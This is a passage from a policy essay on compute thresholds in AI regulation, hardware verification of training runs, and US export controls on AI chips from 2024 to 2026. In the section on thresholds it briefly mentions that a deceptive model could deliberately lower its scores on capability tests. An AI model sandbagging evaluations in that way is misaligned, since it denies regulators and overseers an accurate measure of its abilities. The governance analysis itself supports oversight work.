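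| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
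| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Similar to California, with registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Similar to California, with yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In December 2025, by contrast, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which expands government oversight of the most advanced models but keeps it voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order stops short of licensing. American thresholds therefore depend on three states, though their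 laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

The move from a cost test to a revenue test also changed who has the heavier duties. A company that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing can train the largest model and still not count as a large developer. The states have therefore given the lighter duties to groups with no customers, which are the groups the early pessimists worried about.

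### Whether compute tracks risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at GovAI, argued that compute should be a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then decide from that examination what the developer has to do. They compared it to the EU's law on online platforms, which requires a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Any harm from a platform that large will be widespread, though its size doesn't show that it is harmful.

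The case for compute thresholds rests mainly on convenience. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, while it can still improve its security. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the code or data. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer also can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

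They admitted that the link between compute and danger is loose. More compute usually lowers a model's average error, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk was too loose to be useful. She complained that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which size. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already been trained with six times the compute limit that the executive order set for biological models, apparently without being much more dangerous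 than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that limit by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Her main evidence is that small models keep catching up with big ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

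Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the saving, however, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The better model therefore needed about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving still matters for a fixed threshold, because a few such savings would bring a model from well above the threshold to below it.

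Hooker also listed gaps in the definitions. Some models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any given question, and the laws did not specify whether to count all of them. Products often combine several models with search engines and other tools, so a group of models that are each below the threshold might together be more dangerous than one model above it. Two models with the same compute also get the same treatment, even if only one has had safety training.

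Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real problems but had misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing laws used them. The executive order required reports, and the AI Act lets a developer argue that its model is safe. Under either law, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing. This answers the complaint about harmless models fairly well. It does less to address dangerous models below the threshold, because the threshold gives nobody a reason to examine them. Heim and Koessler relied on other laws to deal with those.

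Hooker proposed ranking each year's models on several measures, including tests of specific dangers, and examining the top 5% to 10%. The cutoff would adjust automatically as the field changed, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would fall above it. A fixed percentage would also select the same share of models in a harmless year as in a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler preferred to filter models by compute first and then test their capabilities, because the tests are expensive and a developer or a deceptive model can deliberately lower the scores.

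Hooker, Heim and Koessler agreed that regulators would have to revise the thresholds, but whether to raise or lower them isn't obvious. Better algorithms make models trained with the same compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper chips bring more developers above it, which is a reason to raise it if regulators can't supervise them all. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of more than 200 above 10²⁶ by 2030. The states' revenue test limits how many more developers will face the heavier duties, because the number of companies with $500 million in revenue will rise more slowly than the number of large models.

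### Reasoning models and compute after pre-training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. Developers train this skill mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This happens after pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Reasoning models use more compute both in reinforcement learning and each time they answer a question, which causes two problems for thresholds.

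The problem with reinforcement learning is easier to solve. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% for the language models they knew of. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training. If the two stages use the same amount of compute, counting only pre-training misses half of the total.

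Legislators had mostly not taken the advice. The introduction to the EU's AI Act tells developers to count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that a model produces for training another model). New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model takes on the legal duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

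A limit of one third may be far too high for reasoning training. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that teaches a model to use longer reasoning can greatly improve its performance with very little data and compute. A company could therefore greatly increase a published model's abilities and remain well below the limit.

Inference, or running the finished model, is harder to deal with. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Llama 3.1 405B therefore uses as much compute in inference as in training once it has processed about 47 trillion tokens, three times its training data. Popular models can reach such totals. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* mentions a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training compute, and predicts that inference's share will grow.

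In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing legal threshold based its duties on training compute and none on inference. The laws therefore treat a model that gets the right answer after a thousand attempts the same as one with the same training compute that tries only once. In one illustration from the paper, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many times, which would put that model below even the EU's threshold.

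The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could break the whole approach. He noted that extra inference stops helping at some point unless researchers find ways to use it, so a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much. But he also included a chart showing a reasoning system that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Heim and Koessler had estimated that all improvements after pre-training were worth at most 5 to 20 times more training compute, and doubted that these would let a model skip several generations. They had suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, but that margin would not cover the hundredfold difference in the *Beyond Training* illustration.

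*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the two kinds of compute together on a logarithmic scale:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

where *a* and *b* are weights that someone would have to choose. If the weights are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much inference. The trouble, as Ord pointed out, is that inference depends on how somebody uses the model. The developer can't report a figure for a customer who will decide next year to let the model think for a week. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it won't even know who the customers are. Ord suggested that a second, lower training threshold alongside 10²⁶ might save the approach.

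Training compute can also fall from one leading model to the next. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for the earlier and generally less capable GPT-4.5. The thresholds still identify the largest developers, which continue to use enormous amounts of compute. But the thresholds were never very good at identifying which of those developers' models is the most dangerous, and compute has become a worse guide to this.

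### Checking what developers report

The laws also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures or find undeclared training runs. Lying would be risky for a large company with many employees and a cloud provider, but it might not be for a government that wanted to break a treaty.

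Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had proposed a solution seven months before the first threshold. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's lab DeepMind.) Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted inspectors to be able to detect a forbidden training run without reading the developer's code or data. His plan has these steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip pauses it briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory. The chip's owner keeps the copy, and the chip records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy but doesn't reveal what is in it.
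2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must show that one of its declared training runs would have produced that copy. If it can't, it has probably hidden a run.
5. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can assemble a secret stockpile.

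The chip has to make copies at random times, because an owner who knew when one was due could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. Inspectors have to visit to check for physical damage, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its security, but rarely without damaging it.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from each forbidden run. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, the number they must check to catch it with probability *p* is about

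s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit worked through a global example with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts thirty days would occupy about 1,300 of them. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have made at least one, so *q*, their share of all ten million chips, is about 0.00012. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

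The estimate is encouraging but depends heavily on its assumptions. If the world had ten times as many chips, or the limit were ten times lower, the method would require roughly ten times as many inspectors. Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips, so the method works best near the frontier.

Shavit acknowledged several unsolved problems. Buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Repeating a training run to check its record would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between chips would keep the results from matching exactly. The system also can't stop anyone from copying a forbidden model once it exists, or from running it on ordinary graphics cards. The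 growing use of inference makes the last problem more serious than it looked in 2023.

By 2026 the proposal had led to more designs, but none of the threshold laws used anything like it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest would also regulate training runs from 10²² FLOP, less than a thirtieth of GPT-3's, and computers with the power of just 16 H100s. By Shavit's arithmetic, verifying a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 2,000 inspectors for the stock of chips he assumed. A ban at 10²⁷ would need only a few but would permit runs more than twenty times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

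### What a threshold does

None of the threshold laws in force limits how much compute a developer may use. In California, a company may train a model with 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP if it publishes its safety framework and files its reports. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, but the amount of compute only determines which developers have that duty. Whether a developer changes what it builds depends on the quality of its tests, the size of the fines and the skill of the officials who read its reports.

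Thresholds are therefore mainly a way of choosing whom other rules apply to. They let legislators regulate a few rich companies without burdening everyone else who writes software, which would have been much harder without the earlier work on measuring compute. Other tests could partly serve the same purpose, as the states' use of revenue shows. In the EU, the Commission can already consider a model's number of users.

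A compute threshold becomes a separate policy lever when a government can physically enforce it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling the newest AI chips only to developers who accept oversight, and allowing only those developers to train models that might be dangerous. A government could then stop a training run by withholding the hardware, which none of the threshold laws allows it to do. It would need to know who has the chips and how they are using them, which current laws leave developers to report themselves.

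## 2024 to 2026: how well the export controls have held

The export controls on China are the main case of a government withholding chips, so they show how such a policy fares over several years. Since late 2024 the United States has extended the controls to memory chips and then to most of the world, though it dropped the worldwide rule before companies had to comply. It stopped Nvidia from selling one chip to China and later allowed it to sell a much faster one. In November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia, it tightened the rules again.

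### The last Biden rules

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI chip designers had been buying from South Korea.

The bureau also applied the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making machines built abroad, including some that merely contain a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It treated software licence keys like the software they unlock, which affects American chip-design tools because users need new keys to renew their licences.

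The bureau still justified the controls mainly by citing China's military and surveillance, as it had in 2022, but it added that advanced AI could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. Many AI safety researchers share that worry, though it is about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a far broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen close partners had broad exemptions, while most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import. The rule also covered exports of the parameters of the most advanced unpublished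 models, with the same cut-off as Biden's executive order on AI, 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

That week the Bureau of Industry and Security also issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories. TSMC had made processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei was on the US blacklist. Factories now had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless it was shown not to be, either by a trusted designer or in one of a few other ways.

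Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the worldwide rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening American companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries that it had put in a second tier. The bureau promised a replacement. It sent a draft for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

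For eighteen months, companies in countries such as Singapore could therefore buy advanced chips without a licence and rent the computing power to Chinese firms, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* describes. A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary still needed a licence to receive the chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the bureau had to remind exporters of this in May 2026, although the requirement dated from 2023.

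### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits, and could still legally sell it to China in early 2025. NPR reported that officials had shelved a plan to restrict the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Soon after that report, in April, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for each sale. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders, according to NPR's *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* (2025), and its sales in China had exceeded $17 billion the year before.

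The restriction lasted three months, until the administration agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume sales. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the company about possible security holes in the H20 and discouraging Chinese firms from buying it.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100 (15,824), with more and faster memory. Within eight months, the government went from restricting a slower chip to permitting one almost seven times as fast.

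The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips that score below 21,000, and read their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names as an example, scores about 20,900. The main conditions are:

- The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.
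- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers, it could have sent up to 500,000 to China. The cap applies to each product separately, so it doesn't limit China's total compute relative to America's.

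The government also suspended a September 2025 rule that extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list. The suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic and military products. Khan had warned in 2019 that China might retaliate against chip controls, and rare earths turned out to be a chokepoint it could use.

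### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether some had gone to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the government left it off the Entity List for another seventeen months.

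According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*, news organisations reported in November 2026 that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The article says that Huang admitted the affair and resigned on 12 November. It adds that the attorney general had said investigators had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy, and that Beijing denied she was.

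On 23 November, three days after the resignation, the government put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day. Trump said he had persuaded the board to do so, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers anywhere also need one if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.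 The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or viewer sees next.

"Large" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. In H100s that is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 758 of them could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about twelve days but would need over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit therefore allows a good deal of research but makes it hard to train a frontier model.

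The rule may be open to challenge in court. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

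In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. Agencies don't usually announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around the existing controls, even though the phrase "super intelligence" might suggest a new concern with takeoff.

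### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress tried to make the controls stricter through four bills, including the Remote Access Security Act. They hoped to attach the bills to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to a plan to include three export-control measures. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but that the Senate had already failed to open debate on its own version, for reasons that had little to do with chips. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

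*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people who told Eastland that in early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three of the bills in the final text. Congress still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
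| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Approved for the final text |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad | Approved for the final text |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment, then apply US controls to their firms if talks fail | Approved, with softer terms on servicing |
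| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access | Not one of the three, though the AI Overwatch Act partly covers its subject |

Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so the AI Overwatch Act's ban would begin just above the chips that Trump had allowed.

The MATCH Act addresses the differences between American and allied rules that remained from 2023. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version gives diplomats 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade the allies. If they fail, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign firms itself, unless waiting would do no serious harm to national security. After a late change, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. The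 Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill.

### Why the policy kept changing

The chokepoints hardly changed during these two years. ASML still had no competitor in EUV lithography, and Nvidia still relied on TSMC. American policy changed because the government wanted other things, including a share of Nvidia's revenue, a truce with China and good relations with countries that wanted to buy chips. Nvidia also lobbied hard. One bill would have given American customers first claim on AI chips, and in 2025 Nvidia helped, with White House support, to get it removed from the defence act. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

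The Megaspeed case suggests that lack of evidence was not the main obstacle to tighter controls. The government had been investigating for two years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that other agencies had wanted to blacklist the company for months but that "Commerce has the pen". The government acted within days once the scandal made delay politically damaging.

Anyone who plans to use chip controls to manage dangerous AI has to allow for governments relaxing them. Owning a chokepoint lets a government stop sales, but it also makes those sales valuable, and in some years officials will prefer the money or the diplomatic favour. Agencies can relax export rules as quickly as they issue them. A statute like the ones in the defence bill would be harder to reverse, but also harder to correct.

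### Finding out where a chip is

Licences for chips going to Southeast Asia are of limited use if nobody can tell where the chips go afterwards. Chip location verification is meant to help. In the best-known design, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described in 2024, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

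maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies that fast to a server in Singapore is not in China, although it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

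A slow reply shows very little, because a congested network can delay a message from the next building. The method therefore needs servers near where the chips are supposed to be. It also works only if nobody extracts the secret key. It can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though a chip that stops answering gives inspectors a reason to visit. Above all, it doesn't identify the user. A chip in Singapore that trains a Chinese company's model would pass the test, so the rules on remote access still depend on data centres checking their customers.

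An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. At the end of November 2026, as Eastland reported, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This requirement is contractual and applies to only some of Nvidia's customers. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal duty and cover other chip makers.

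Tracking also has a commercial cost, because features that reassure American officials give Chinese officials a reason to prefer Huawei. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025, one of their complaints was that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips.

### Compute in China and the United States

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected public records of large AI computers and added up their performance. In March 2025, about 75% of that performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Their records covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese operators had become more secretive, so China's true share could be noticeably higher. The figures also count computers by location, so computers in Malaysia that work for a Chinese company do not appear in China's share.

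Estimates of China's own chip production differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Much of the difference is because SemiAnalysis included chips assembled from processors that TSMC had made before it cut off the supply. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, does 16-bit arithmetic about 80% as fast as an H100. Even if all the chips were that fast, the two estimates would be equivalent to about 160,000 and 640,000 H100s.

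SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production once the company had used up its imported stock. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT might produce two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 chips. If that is right, the December 2024 rule restricted a key input that the 2022 rule had missed.

Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 controls and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei would make about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He calculated this by multiplying each chip's expected production by its performance. He has an interest in showing that the policy works, and the later figures are forecasts. But they show how Huawei could make more chips every year and still fall further behind Nvidia.

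American licences could add more compute than Chinese factories do. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that HeadTopics cites. Those chips would equal about 135,000 H100s if they were all as slow as the H20, and about 900,000 if they were all H200s. The high figure is more than the larger estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025. However, approved chips may not be delivered. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. It then stopped selling the H200 to China.

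### Smuggling and rented chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from scattered press investigations and legal cases, which reveal an unknown share of the smuggling. If most of the chips were as good as an H100, the central estimate is close to what Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year.

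That is far more than ordinary leakage, but it is still small compared with the purchases of the largest American technology companies, each of which was buying several hundred thousand such chips a year. Smugglers' customers also pay more and get no support from Nvidia. The controls have therefore raised prices and limited supply without cutting it off.

There is no comparable estimate for rented chips, partly because much of the renting was legal and nobody had to report it. In a letter described by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. When Huang resigned, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent more capacity abroad before new restrictions arrived. Shares in the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax fell by 12% and 8.4%, a sign that investors thought access to American chips still mattered.

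Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones. Epoch AI compared the dates on which each country's models first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The comparison misses models that companies keep for internal use, and it doesn't measure how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers can learn from American research and train on the outputs of American models, and both would keep the gap small even if the controls worked well. Having fewer chips also limits how many experiments developers can run and how many customers they can serve, and test scores don't measure either effect.

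### DeepSeek as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model based on it, R1, in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

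6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the reported chip time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a third of the H800's top speed at 16 bits. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the figures are believable. By these figures, V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than an eleventh of the training compute.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek noted that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff costs and the price of the chips. The run used 2,048 chips for about two months. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to some 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including H800s, H100s and H20s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, which is based largely on unnamed sources.

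Many people took DeepSeek's V3 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even helped China. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't buy H100s, so they found ways to do much of the arithmetic at 8 bits and to keep the chips busy while data moved over their slower connections. DeepSeek then published the model and many of its methods, so other Chinese companies could build on them. If scarcity leads to better algorithms, chip controls lose some of their effect.

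Supporters of the controls argue that DeepSeek's V3 is evidence about the badly drawn 2022 rule, which allowed the H800s it was trained on, and much weaker evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 roughly fit this trend, seven to ten months behind American models. He competes with DeepSeek, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because companies with more chips can use better methods too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, had persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

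The second reading better explains who can lead, because a company with ten times the chips can use DeepSeek's methods and still have ten times the compute. But the first matters more to someone worried about dangerous models, because a group with 2,048 second-best chips could come within a year of the frontier. The controls can delay a determined developer, but they can't keep it from any particular ability for long.

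### The case against the controls

The simplest complaint about the controls is that they cost American and allied companies sales, which pay for their research. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Nvidia loses less than it appears to when demand elsewhere exceeds what it can make, because it can use the same factory capacity to supply other customers. The January 2026 rule is based on the same assumption, since it requires proof that exports to China will not delay American orders. Equipment makers have a stronger complaint because they have fewer alternative customers.

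Huang's main objection was that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. In 2025 he called them a failure because they had made Chinese companies buy from domestic designers and led Beijing to invest aggressively in its own supply chain. According to Trend's Slovak report *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% at the start of Biden's term to 50%. ASML's chief financial officer made the same argument against the MATCH Act. Sales give Chinese designers money and customers who report faults and write software for their chips. Once those chips are good enough, the chokepoint is gone and China may start exporting them.

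The fall in market share is weaker evidence than it seems. A ban on the best product reduces its maker's share even if local alternatives haven't improved. China had also wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before 2022, as the bureau pointed out in its December 2024 rule. And when the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that China would pursue self-reliance whatever chips the United States let it buy.

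Still, the controls on chips help China's plan to make its own, because they give Chinese designers customers and give every large buyer a reason to want the plan to succeed. The controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips those designers can make. Flynn thought in 2020 that this made equipment the better target. The production estimates support him so far, since Huawei seems to be held back more by a shortage of memory and advanced factories than by a shortage of customers. Selling H200s while restricting equipment is consistent with that view, but the sales give China a large amount of compute in the meantime.

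The controls may also make cooperation on AI safety harder. A Chinese official who believes that the United States wants to hold his country back has little reason to accept American proposals for inspecting data centres. Defenders of the controls reply that China negotiates when it wants something. The truce of 2025, in which both governments gave up restrictions in exchange for concessions, gives them some support. But it also made chip controls something to trade, and a government that relaxes them for rare earths or a share of sales will find it harder to convince China, or the Netherlands, that they are about safety.

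## Whether the lever works at any takeoff speed

Governments needed months or years to prepare most of the chip controls they adopted between 2022 and 2026, so they probably couldn't prepare new ones during a takeoff that lasts days. In 2022 David Manheim, who studies risk and public policy, argued that governance can still matter in a fast takeoff if it takes effect beforehand.

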